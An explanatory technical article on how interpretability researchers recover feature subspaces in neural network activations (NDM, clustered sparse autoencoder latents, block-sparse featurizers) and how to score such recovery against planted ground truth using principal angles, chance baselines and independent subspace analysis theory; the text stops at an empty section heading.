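# How to judge recovered feature subspaces when no ground truth exists

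## Feature subspaces and the methods that look for them

A feature subspace is a linear subspace of a neural network's activation space that holds one kind of information about the input, such as the word before the current one or the day of the week that a sentence mentions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, want to divide a network's internal state into such subspaces and study each one separately. Several recent methods attempt this using only the network's activations, without human labels. For a network trained on real data, nobody knows the correct division, so researchers judge the results by indirect measures. It is unclear whether a good score on those measures means that the division is correct.

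### Activations, features and superposition

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a vector of numbers called an activation. A language model computes one activation per layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). In GPT-2 Small, an early language model used in many of these experiments, that vector has 768 entries. Most of the research studies the residual stream, the vector in a transformer that every layer reads from and adds to.

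Single entries of an activation rarely mean much by themselves. Researchers usually assume that a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction W_i and strength x_i, the activation is the sum of x_i W_i over all features. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 mutually orthogonal directions, but a language model plausibly represents far more features than that. It can do so by using directions that are not all orthogonal. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

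Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network to study the effect, and researchers still use it. It compresses a long list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h, then tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The vector b holds one offset per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible.

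The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1]. Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 0.8. Then h = 0.8, Wᵀh = (0.8, −0.8), and the ReLU outputs (0.8, 0), which matches the input. The network also recovers the second feature when it is active alone. But if both are active at 0.8, then h = 0 and the output is (0, 0), so the network loses both. Sharing the dimension causes no error as long as the two features never occur together.

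With five features in two dimensions, each rarely active, Elhage and colleagues found that the directions settle into a regular pentagon. An active feature of strength 1 then produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on its two neighbors and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 on the two farther features. The ReLU removes the negative readings, a small negative b removes the positive ones, and slightly longer columns of W make up for what b subtracts from the active feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) proves, under two models of the input, that a suitable b makes it possible to tell from the output exactly which features are active. But the network may not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes how some columns of W can shrink to almost zero, depending on the data and the width of h, which leaves those features absent from the activations.

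### Feature groups

Elhage and colleagues tied superposition to sparsity because features can overlap if each is rarely active. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that mutual exclusiveness may be the more fundamental condition, since the two-feature example fails only when both features are active at once. Mutual exclusiveness is also very common. For example, the previous token can be only one token in the vocabulary, the subject of a sentence can't be Alice if it is Bob, and two digits that sum to 5 don't also sum to 6.

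A feature group is a set of features in which at most one is active at a time, and the set is independent of other such sets. For example, "the previous token is X", for all possible X, would be one group, and "the subject is Y" might be another. A group behaves like a variable in a computer program, and its features are like the values the variable can take.

This favors keeping the groups apart during training. Features from the same group never occur together, so overlap between their directions does little harm, but features from different groups often do, and overlap between them corrupts the reconstruction. Reconstruction error is therefore lowest when each group has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, with superposition only inside the subspaces. Elhage and colleagues had already seen a small version of this with four features in two dimensions, where pairs that always occurred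 together took perpendicular directions and pairs that never did took opposite ones.

Huang and Hahn tested the idea on a toy network with 12 dimensions and 40 features, split into two groups of 20. Each group had no active features on a quarter of the inputs. On the rest, one randomly chosen feature in the group was active, with a strength between 0 and 1. Both groups therefore had an active feature on 0.75² ≈ 56% of inputs. After training, every feature direction in one group was perpendicular to every one in the other, and each group occupied five dimensions.

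In further runs, the orthogonality weakened when each group was inactive three quarters of the time, so that both were active on only 6% of inputs. In another run, four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features had to share ten dimensions, which was too few. The network superposed the two larger groups, whose individual features were active less often. One should therefore expect orthogonal subspaces when groups often occur together and the space has enough dimensions. When they turn to language models, Huang and Hahn acknowledge that strong orthogonality is an assumption.

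Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and the larger Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither means much without the other. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. If latitude and longitude were independent, for example, they would count as two features.

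Huang and Hahn suggest that each feature group can be treated as one irreducible feature in this sense, but the two definitions match only loosely. Engels and colleagues give "breed of dog", with a separate perpendicular direction for each breed, as an example of a *reducible* feature, because the breeds never co-occur. By Huang and Hahn's definition, the same breeds form a feature group. So two methods can disagree about a subspace because they were designed to find different things.

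### Neighbor distance minimization

Huang and Hahn's own method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), implements the group picture literally by dividing the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces. This division, called a partition, consists of an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space, and a list of subspace dimensions that add up to the full dimension. Multiplying an activation by R and cutting the result into consecutive pieces of the listed lengths gives the activation's position in each subspace.

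Huang and Hahn explain the principle with a three-dimensional example. Three features lie in the xy plane and form one group, and two more lie on the z axis and form another. Every activation is the sum of one feature from each group. The activations fall on three lines when projected onto the xy plane and on one line when projected onto the z axis. If the space is instead split incorrectly, into the xz plane and the y axis, the projection onto the xz plane mixes one coordinate from the first group with the whole of the second, and the points spread out over an area.

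Points on a line are closer to their neighbors than the same number of points spread over an area. A thousand points on a line of length 1 are about 0.001 apart, while a thousand points in a square of side 1 are about 0.03 apart. A correct partition should therefore bring every point closer to its nearest neighbor within each subspace.

NDM turns this into a training objective:

1. Rotate a large set of activations by the current R and cut them into pieces.
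2. For each activation, and separately in each subspace, find the other activation whose piece is nearest.
3. Add up these distances over the subspaces and average over the activations.
4. Change R by gradient descent to lower the total, while keeping it orthogonal.

Without the orthogonality constraint, training could bring the total down simply by shrinking everything. The separate search in step 2 matters too. Two sentences with the same previous token and different topics can be neighbors in one subspace and far apart in another. (Neighbor distance is also related to entropy, which supplies a second justification for the method.)

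Gradient descent cannot choose the subspaces' dimensions, so NDM starts with many small subspaces of equal size and merges them. In GPT-2 Small, it started with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions each. At intervals, NDM estimates the mutual information between each pair of subspaces (how much the position in one reveals about the position in the other) and divides it by the pair's combined dimension. It merges pairs that score above a threshold, up to three pairs in the first round. Training then continues with the neighbor search running in the merged subspaces, and ends when no pair exceeds the threshold. In GPT-2 Small, the best setting left 11 to 13 subspaces, depending on the layer.

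Once the method merges two groups into one subspace, no later step can split them, and no subspace can be smaller than the starting size. Huang and Hahn think models very likely keep some variables with few values, such as sentiment, in subspaces with far fewer than 32 dimensions.

The argument about crowded lines suggests that searching among more activations should work better, and in GPT-2 it generally did, up to about 410,000. In the toy networks, however, Huang and Hahn found it crucial to search among only four, and they do not know why.

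### Clustering the latents of a sparse autoencoder

An older method starts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that reconstructs each activation from a few of many learned directions, called latents. The encoder computes a strength for each latent, using a ReLU to prevent negative values. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active latents. Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on Mistral 7B with 65,536 latents, sixteen times the number of dimensions in the activation.

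An SAE's unit is a single direction, which fits a circle badly. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from one circle. With two latents, the SAE had to use both on every point. With ten, the latents spread around the circle and only some of them fired on each point. The sparsity penalty favors the ten-latent solution, so a large SAE tends to use many latents for one two-dimensional feature. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from a real language model, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, at opposite ends of a single temperature curve.

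If many latents lie in the plane of one feature, grouping them should recover the plane. Engels and colleagues did this in three steps. First, they clustered the latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. Second, they rebuilt every activation using only the latents of one cluster, and discarded activations on which none of them fired. Third, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to look for irreducible shapes such as circles in the rebuilt points. They found the weekday, month and year circles in GPT-2 this way.

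For Mistral 7B they linked each latent to its two most similar latents, cut every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took each connected set as a cluster. Latents on opposite sides of a flat circle have a similarity of −1, so they end up in the same cluster only if the SAE has learned a chain of latents between them. If six latents are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbors are 60 degrees apart and have a similarity of exactly 0.5, so their links are kept. With five, the similarity drops to 0.31 and every link is cut.

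Later work changes the clustering step. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) clusters the directions around low-dimensional subspaces, where ordinary clustering uses central points. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) group latents by when they fire, and count two latents as related if they fire together unusually often or unusually rarely. They argue that similar directions may not be enough to identify a group. In their account, an SAE can cover a curved feature with a small fixed set of latents that all work together, or with many latents that each respond to one stretch of it. Trained SAEs mostly do something in between, which blurs the clusters.

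The clusters' spans can overlap and need not fill the space, so they do not form a partition. Huang and Hahn converted them into one to compare them with NDM. They went through the clusters in order, took the main directions of each cluster's reconstructions, and removed from each later cluster any directions already assigned to an earlier one. The result depends on the order because the first of two overlapping clusters keeps the shared directions.

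### Block-sparse featurizers

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) build the subspace into the autoencoder from the start. They assume that an activation is a sum of a few points, each from its own low-dimensional subspace. So their block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) replace the single latent with a block of b directions that switches on or off as a whole.

The encoder outputs b coordinates for each block, which may be negative. The featurizer then computes the norm of each block's coordinate vector, keeps the k blocks with the largest norms, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds the activation with a linear decoder. Suppose there are three blocks of two dimensions, with coordinates (3, 4), (1, 0) and (0, −6), and k = 2. The norms are 5, 1 and 6, so the first and third blocks are kept unchanged. A rule that kept the two single coordinates largest in absolute value would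 keep the 4 and the −6 but drop the 3. The first block would still be active, but its point would be wrongly placed at (0, 4) instead of (3, 4).

A block's norm indicates how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block indicates the feature's value, such as the angle of a curve in an image. Rotating the axes inside a block changes neither the norm nor the reconstruction, provided the decoder rotates with them, so the meaning belongs to the subspace as a whole rather than to any particular set of axes within it.

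Fel and colleagues tried three versions, mainly on vision models. The Vanilla BSF works as above, with separate encoder and decoder weights. The Grassmannian BSF makes the directions within each block orthonormal and uses the decoder's transpose, scaled by one number, as the encoder. The Group Lasso BSF has no fixed k. It subtracts a threshold from every block's norm, sets any negative result to zero, and drops the blocks at zero. With a threshold of 2, the norms 5, 1 and 6 become 3, 0 and 4.

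The blocks of a BSF need not be orthogonal to each other, unlike the subspaces in an NDM partition, and their dimensions can add up to far more than the activation's. A BSF therefore allows superposition between subspaces, while NDM allows it only within them.

### What is missing in a real network

These methods are unnecessary in the toy network because W is known, and the feature subspace for a group is the span of that group's columns in W. For a trained language model, we have only the activations h. We don't know x (the features and their strengths on each input), W (the feature directions), how many subspaces there are, or what dimensions they have.

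The subspaces a method finds depend a good deal on settings that the researcher picks. In one series of NDM runs on four layers of GPT-2 Small, raising the merging threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the number of subspaces per layer from between 5 and 8 to between 14 and 19. When Mistral's latents are clustered, a low similarity cutoff puts them all in one cluster, a high one leaves each latent on its own, and the weekday cluster appears only at cutoffs in between. For a BSF, the researcher fixes the number of blocks and the size b in advance. A rotation that minimizes neighbor distance exists for any set of activations, whether or not they contain feature groups, so getting a partition from NDM is not evidence that the network has one.

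Researchers therefore use proxies, which are quantities they can measure without ground truth (the features and subspaces that really structure the activations) and treat as evidence of correct recovery. They also use proxies to choose a partition, so if the proxy is misleading, the choice is too. Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of NDM settings on GPT-2 Small and reported the partition that scored best on one proxy, how much an intervention's effects concentrate in a single subspace. Fel and colleagues compared block sizes by the number of bits needed to describe an activation.

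A proxy should be judged by whether recovery improves when its score rises. High scores for correct subspaces aren't enough, because wrong subspaces may score just as well or better. For example, explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that a reconstruction captures, rises when a BSF gets larger blocks, whatever the size of the true subspaces. Testing a proxy requires a case where both its score and the true subspaces are available. A planted model, which is a synthetic dataset or small trained network whose feature groups were fixed in advance, makes this possible when combined with an exact definition of what counts as recovering those groups.

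## What it means to recover a subspace correctly

Suppose a planted model has two feature groups whose true subspaces we know, and a method returns two subspaces. To score the method, we need to measure how close two subspaces are and know how close two unrelated subspaces would be by chance. There must also be a single right answer, which exists only under certain conditions.

### Measuring the angle between subspaces

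A subspace has no preferred axes. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the xy plane, and so do (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), although the two pairs have no vector in common. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) therefore treats a subspace as the set of all its orthonormal bases (sets of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span it). Any of these bases represents the same subspace, so the score must not depend on which one a method returns.

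Principal angles meet this requirement. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between unit vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. The number of zero angles is the number of dimensions that the two subspaces share. If the columns of matrices A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values of AᵀB are the cosines of the principal angles.

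Ye and Lim note that any distance between subspaces of equal dimension must be a function of these angles, provided it stays the same when the whole space rotates. The various scores in the literature differ only in how they combine the angles. A common choice is the average squared cosine, or projection overlap:

overlap = (cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θₘ) / m

This measure is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the same sum without dividing by m. If each subspace is spanned by axes of one shared coordinate system, the undivided sum is the number of axes the two have in common.

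Suppose the true subspace is the xy plane, and the recovered plane is the same plane tilted by 30 degrees about the x axis. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, cos 30°, sin 30°) form a basis of the recovered plane. AᵀB has 1 and 0.866 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees. The overlap is (1 + cos² 30°)/2 = (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. If the tilt increases to 90 degrees, the recovered plane becomes the xz plane and the overlap drops only to 0.5, even though the method misses the y direction completely.

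*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, which would give 0.933 for the 30-degree tilt. Overlap figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

Projection overlap also gives every dimension equal weight, however little the activations vary along it. If 99% of a group's variance lies along x and 1% along y, the xz plane has an overlap of 0.5 with the true xy plane but captures 99% of the variance. The missing 1% might be noise or the only evidence of a rarely active feature.

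### Precision and recall

When the true and recovered subspaces have different dimensions, one number isn't enough to compare them. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses two, recall and precision, borrowing the terms from information retrieval. Recall is the share of the true subspace that lies inside the recovered one, and precision is the share of the recovered subspace that lies inside the true one. Both are the same sum of squared cosines, divided by the true dimension for recall and by the recovered dimension for precision, so the two scores are equal when the dimensions are equal.

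ELROND looks for directions in the vector representation of a diffusion model's prompt along which the images generated from that prompt change. To test it against a known answer, Skierś and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on images of single shapes. Squares varied only in color, which takes three numbers. Triangles varied in color and size, and circles in color, size and position. A vector of nine numbers described each image's shape and attributes, and a linear map converted it to a 64-dimensional vector. ELROND searched for directions in that 64-dimensional space.

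| Shape | True dimension | Recovered dimension | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

The circle's precision is low, at 0.968 × 6/8, almost entirely because of the two extra dimensions. The recovered subspace contains nearly all of the true one.

### Overlap by chance

A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures, on average, r/d of any other subspace, including the true one. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) gives a short proof. Let P be the matrix that projects onto the random subspace. Since every direction is equally likely, the average of P must be a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. The trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries) is always r and the trace of cI is cd, so c = r/d. By the same argument,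 a random subspace captures r/d of the activations' total variance on average, however unevenly that variance is spread.

In GPT-2 Small, with d = 768, chance overlap is 0.08 for a 64-dimensional subspace but 0.78 for a 600-dimensional one. Two 600-dimensional subspaces of this space must share at least 432 dimensions, so their overlap can't fall below 0.72. One way to adjust for chance is to subtract r/d from the overlap and divide by 1 − r/d, which puts chance at 0 and perfect recovery at 1. An overlap of 0.875 then becomes 0.86 for the 64-dimensional subspace and only 0.43 for the 600-dimensional one.

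*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Unrelated subspaces should therefore be nearly orthogonal by chance, so near-orthogonality is not evidence that training separated them.

Overlap above chance is also weak evidence that a subspace is correct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces for a language model's persona across domains such as medicine and code. The average overlap was 0.513, about 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. But the corresponding subspaces for writing style overlapped more, at 0.801, and those for topic reached 0.455. Subspaces computed from the same network's activations may overlap far more than random ones for reasons largely unrelated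 to the feature.

The ELROND scores depend on the baseline in a similar way. A random eight-dimensional subspace of the 64-dimensional space would average a recall of only 0.125 for the circle. But all the training vectors lay in nine of the 64 dimensions. A method that found those nine and then picked eight at random would average a recall of 8/9 ≈ 0.89 and a precision of 6/9 ≈ 0.67, not far below the actual 0.968 and 0.726. The result for the square is much more convincing, because the same random selection would average 0.33, compared with the actual 0.956.

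### Splitting, merging and miscounted dimensions

A partition contains several subspaces, so it can have errors that don't appear when comparing a single pair. A method can split one true subspace across several recovered ones, or merge several true subspaces into one. It can also find the right region of the space but return too many or too few dimensions. The table below shows how these errors affect the scores for A, where A and B are orthogonal true subspaces with four dimensions each.

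| Recovered subspace | Precision for A | Recall for A |
|---|---|---|
| A exactly | 1 | 1 |
| A and B merged | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half of A, with the other half in another subspace | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three of A's four dimensions | 1 | 0.75 |
| A plus two unused dimensions | 0.67 | 1 |
| Half of A and half of B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Merging doesn't affect recall, and some measures don't detect it. The distance that Ye and Lim define for subspaces of different dimensions is zero whenever one contains the other. The average cosine in *Arithmetic in the Wild* reaches 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. By either measure, a method that returned the whole activation space as one subspace would get a perfect score for every feature group.

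Splitting has the opposite effect. Each piece has perfect precision, and recall also looks perfect when computed against all the recovered subspaces together. The error appears only when we match each true subspace with a single recovered one. Fel and colleagues saw ordinary SAEs split planted multi-dimensional features across many latents.

Averages can hide both errors. Suppose there are twelve true subspaces of equal dimension, and a method recovers ten exactly and merges the other two. The average recall is 1, and the average precision over the eleven recovered subspaces is 0.95. The merged subspace is useless for telling its two groups apart, but someone who saw only these averages might conclude that every subspace was slightly off.

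The same thing can happen within a single pair. A 64-dimensional subspace has an overlap of 0.94 if it is right in 60 dimensions and completely wrong in four, or if every dimension is off by about 14 degrees. A method may have lost a whole feature in the first case, whereas in the second it has recovered all of them slightly inaccurately. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) found a related problem when assigning data points to one of two subspaces: the error rate depended more on the individual angles than on an aggregate distance. Reporting the largest angle alongside the average would reveal most such cases.

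A wrong number of dimensions is sometimes harmless. In Huang and Hahn's twelve-dimensional toy network, the two groups occupied five dimensions each, but NDM returned two six-dimensional subspaces because a partition has to cover the whole space. Precision therefore can't exceed 5/6 ≈ 0.83, even though the extra dimensions carry no information about either group. Weighting each direction by the variance of the activations along it would remove this penalty.

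### When the activations determine a unique answer

Even a perfect measure is of limited use if several divisions fit the activations equally well. The most relevant theory comes from independent subspace analysis, which divides a random vector into statistically independent groups of coordinates. It generalizes independent component analysis (ICA), in which every group has one dimension.

Let X be a random vector, such as the activation on a randomly chosen input. An independent subspace analysis of X is an invertible matrix W for which

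WX = (S₁, …, Sₖ),

where the Sᵢ are independent of each other and each is irreducible, meaning that no invertible linear map splits it into smaller independent parts. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), Theis states the central theorem and sketches a proof. If X has a finite covariance and no independent component is Gaussian, such a decomposition exists and is unique, apart from the order of the Sᵢ and invertible changes of coordinates within each one. Nobody needs to know the number of subspaces or their dimensions beforehand.

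Gutch and Theis (2012) explain in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* why irreducibility is necessary. Without it, treating all of X as one group would trivially satisfy the definition. Merging two subspaces would also satisfy it, since the merged group is still independent of the rest.

Engels and colleagues count a feature as reducible if its parts never occur together, but Theis doesn't consider that sufficient. Dog breeds are strongly dependent, since the presence of one rules out the others, so they stay in one subspace under Theis's definition, as they do for Huang and Hahn.

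The Gaussian condition rules out a case in which the data cannot identify the original axes. Let x and y be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The same is true for every other angle, so independence does not distinguish the original axes from rotated ones. If x and y are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the points fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45 degrees. In the diamond, when one coordinate is near its maximum or minimum, the other must be near zero. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and the original axes can be identified.

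Theis's extended theorem groups any Gaussian components into one subspace. That subspace is unique, but there is no correct way to divide it further. This could matter for neural networks, because a sum of many small independent contributions tends toward a Gaussian. If part of an activation consists of many weak features, independence may not be enough to separate them.

The theorem also requires exact independence, which real activations are unlikely to satisfy. Theis warns that a division into groups that are "as independent as possible" cannot be unique, and that the result depends on the algorithm and the measure of dependence. With noisy data, a strict criterion would find no independent parts and return the whole space. Theis's algorithm therefore needs a tolerance, and Theis admits that choosing a threshold is not trivial. NDM's merging threshold has the same role, and the number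 of subspaces NDM found in GPT-2 Small changed considerably with it.

Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, show that one-dimensional components can be identifiable without being independent, as long as knowing one component doesn't change the expected value of another. They also prove that no weaker condition of this kind is enough. Their result concerns single directions, so it does not settle the question for subspaces.

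The right directions inside a subspace are not unique, even when the subspace itself is. Theis mixed a two-dimensional source with a one-dimensional source and ran three standard ICA algorithms on the mixture 100 times. None recovered the original directions, because the two-dimensional source had no independent directions to find. But two of the three algorithms separated the two-dimensional subspace from the one-dimensional one.

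### Nested, correlated and non-orthogonal groups

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons why classical ICA may not suit neural activations: superposition and possible dependence between features. Recovering subspaces instead of directions helps with superposition, which can then occur inside a subspace, but does not remove the problem of dependence.

Nested groups are one example. "Breed of dog" has a value only if the animal is a dog, so it depends on another group, "kind of animal", and the two can't be separate groups under Huang and Hahn's definition. Researchers could treat every combination of animal and breed as a feature in one large group, but they might reasonably want a small subspace for breeds inside a larger one for animals. They have to decide which level counts as the truth before scoring a method, and a score that ignores whether one subspace contains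 another can't distinguish between the levels.

Correlated groups are harder still. *RAVEL* (2024) is a dataset for testing whether interpretability methods can separate an entity's attributes, such as a city's country, language, continent and time zone. A city's country determines its continent, so it is reasonable for a method that looks for independent subspaces to merge the two. But *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods that uses part of the RAVEL data, treats country, continent and language as separate variables. An intervention on a city's country should change the model's answer about the country but not about the continent. A merged subspace would be wrong by this standard, even if it were right by the standard of independence.

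The true subspaces may also not be orthogonal. Engels and colleagues assume only that they are nearly so, meaning that unit vectors from two different subspaces have a dot product of at most some small δ. They also suppose there are far more features than dimensions. An orthogonal partition of a d-dimensional space has at most d subspaces, so it could not match all the features.

Perpendicular subspaces cannot exactly match even two features if those features are not orthogonal. Suppose one feature lies along the x axis and the other along a line 60 degrees away. A pair of perpendicular lines can at best miss both by 15 degrees, for an overlap of 0.93 each, or match one exactly and miss the other by 30 degrees. The phrase "the subspace of the first feature" also becomes ambiguous. The network adds the first feature along the x axis, but reading its strength without interference from the second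 feature requires measuring along a direction perpendicular to the second line, which is 30 degrees away from the x axis. For orthogonal features, the two directions coincide. The uniqueness theorem allows non-orthogonal subspaces because it only requires W to be invertible, but NDM's rotation forces the subspaces to be orthogonal.

### Two senses of "correct"

The country example mixes the question of whether the recovered subspaces match the factors that generated the data with the question of whether they match the variables the network uses. In a planted model, it is easy to assume the two answers agree, because the researcher chose the factors and trained the network on them.

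ELROND's result for the circles shows that the dimensions a model responds to can differ from those that generated its data. Six attributes generated the circles, but the method returned eight dimensions. Skierś and colleagues isolated the two surplus directions and shifted the model's input along each of them for 100 different circles. The images changed six to nine times as much as when they shifted the input by the same amount in random directions outside the recovered subspace. The model was trained only on inputs from nine of the 64 dimensions, so its training did not determine how it should respond elsewhere. Skierś and colleagues conclude that the eight-dimensional answer accurately describes the trained model but not the data.

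The test shows that the model is sensitive to the two directions, and random noise in the estimate would not explain that sensitivity. But the model may not use the directions to represent anything, since no training input required it to.

A network can also have fewer variables than the data has factors. Huang and Hahn's ten-dimensional toy network, for example, superposed the two larger of its four groups. A method that returned one subspace for both would merge two true factors but still describe the network's geometry correctly. A network can also store a variable that is not one of the factors that generated the data. If it were trained to add two random digits, it might store their sum in a subspace of its own. The sum depends on both factors, but anyone trying to understand the network's algorithm would want to find it.

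Synthetic activations generated without a network can test recovery only in the first sense. A small trained network can also test it in the second sense, provided that researchers take the true subspaces from its weights rather than assume it learned the groups they planted.

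## Tests on models with planted feature groups

Researchers test a method by giving it only the activations of a model with planted feature groups, then comparing the subspaces it returns with the true ones. The method returns its subspaces in no particular order, so researchers also need a rule for matching each planted group to a subspace. This rule affects the score. For example, if several groups can match the same subspace, merging those groups may lower the score only slightly.

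### Neighbor distance minimization on toy networks

Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on their 12-dimensional toy network with two groups of 20 features. To check the result, they multiplied the learned rotation R by W, the network's matrix of feature directions. Each column of RW gives one feature's coordinates after the rotation. If a subspace holds only the first group, its rows of RW are zero in every column that belongs to the second group.

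A smaller case has four features in two dimensions. Features A₁ and A₂ point in opposite directions along one line, and B₁ and B₂ do the same along a perpendicular line. The rows of R are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

| | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, row 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| W, row 2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| RW, row 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| RW, row 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

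Both coordinates of the original activation depend on all four features. After the rotation, the first coordinate depends only on group A and the second only on group B.

NDM produced the same pattern in the 12-dimensional network. It started with six two-dimensional subspaces, and after 60,000 training steps each depended on only one group. NDM's own loss also fell as the subspaces became purer. Merging then joined them into two six-dimensional subspaces, one per group. NDM also recovered the correct four subspaces in a test with four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features in 12 dimensions. Before merging, two pairs of subspaces had a normalized mutual information of 0.55 and 0.49, and every other pair was below 0.03, so the merging threshold of 0.04 picked out the right pairs.

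Huang and Hahn then tried two larger networks, one with two groups of 80 features in 32 dimensions and one with groups of 40, 80, 120 and 160 features in 64 dimensions. The recovered subspaces nearly matched the planted groups, but a few small subspaces still mixed features from different groups when merging began, and merging cannot separate them.

The cause seems to be the optimization rather than the objective. Mixed subspaces usually had a higher loss, so the correct division would have scored better, but gradient descent got stuck before reaching it. Longer training and different optimizer settings did not seem to help, but a restart method did. At intervals, Huang and Hahn took the subspace with the largest loss, paired it with another that had a high loss and shared information with it, and scrambled the two with a random rotation. They found this less effective as the number of features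 and dimensions grew.

These four toy networks were also favorable cases because their orthogonal structure was already clear when Huang and Hahn applied NDM. They did not report NDM results for the two networks where that structure weakened, one with groups that were silent 75% of the time and one with only ten dimensions for four groups. The ten-dimensional network failed to reconstruct 16.6% of the variance in its input, compared with 6.6% for twelve dimensions and 1.6% for sixteen. No orthogonal partition can separate the groups exactly in either network. NDM might still return a good approximation, but the planted tests don't show whether it does.

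### Block-sparse featurizers on sums of known shapes

Fel and colleagues tested their block-sparse featurizers on artificial activations, without a network. They defined 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and half were shapes such as circles, disks, spheres and helices, which each span two or three dimensions. They gave every shape the same average size and placed it in the space with a random orientation. Each activation was the sum of one random point from each of four randomly chosen features, with no noise.

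To score a method, Fel and colleagues matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted when the feature was present. They then measured how well that one block reproduced the feature's contribution to the activation. If m is the true contribution, m̂ the block's output and m̄ the average of m, the score is

R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²,

where the sums run over the activations that contain the feature. Suppose the feature is a circle of radius 1 and the block reproduces its x coordinate perfectly but always outputs zero for y. The variance of the circle is 1, half of it in each coordinate, so the error is 0.5 and R² is 0.5.

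The three BSFs averaged between 0.93 and 0.97. An oracle given the true subspaces and the set of active ones reached 0.99. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.53, although its score for each feature could use as many latents as the feature had dimensions.

The BSFs' scores are about as high as one could expect from exactly correct subspaces. A Grassmannian block finds its coordinates by projecting the whole activation onto its subspace, so it also picks up a little of the other three features. A three-dimensional subspace captures on average 3/128 of each, or about 7% in total, which would limit R² to about 0.93. For a line segment, the limit is about 0.98. Much of the remaining error could therefore come from interference between features rather than from incorrect subspaces.

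*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar contrast for another grouped method. On synthetic shapes of known dimension, one group of latents responded across a whole shape, while standard SAEs assigned separate latents to different regions of it. But SAEs do not always fail in the same way. In an earlier test with 48 planted shapes from the same kind of generator, Bhalla and colleagues found that an SAE captured the subspaces best at an intermediate level of sparsity. At other levels, they could still recover the shapes by analyzing the latents afterwards.

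Fel and colleagues also tested two competing methods whose units have several dimensions. The first, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), scored only 0.38. MFA assumes that each activation comes from a single subspace, with weights that express uncertainty about which one, so it cannot represent four features that are present together. When Fel and colleagues let several of the subspaces MFA had learned add up, in some cases after brief further training, the score rose to 0.88. The subspaces were therefore largely usable, and the low score came mainly from how MFA combined them. The second method, SMixAE, improved from 0.71 to 0.85 when they allowed negative coordinates and selected blocks by their norm, as a BSF does.

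### A second study with the same design

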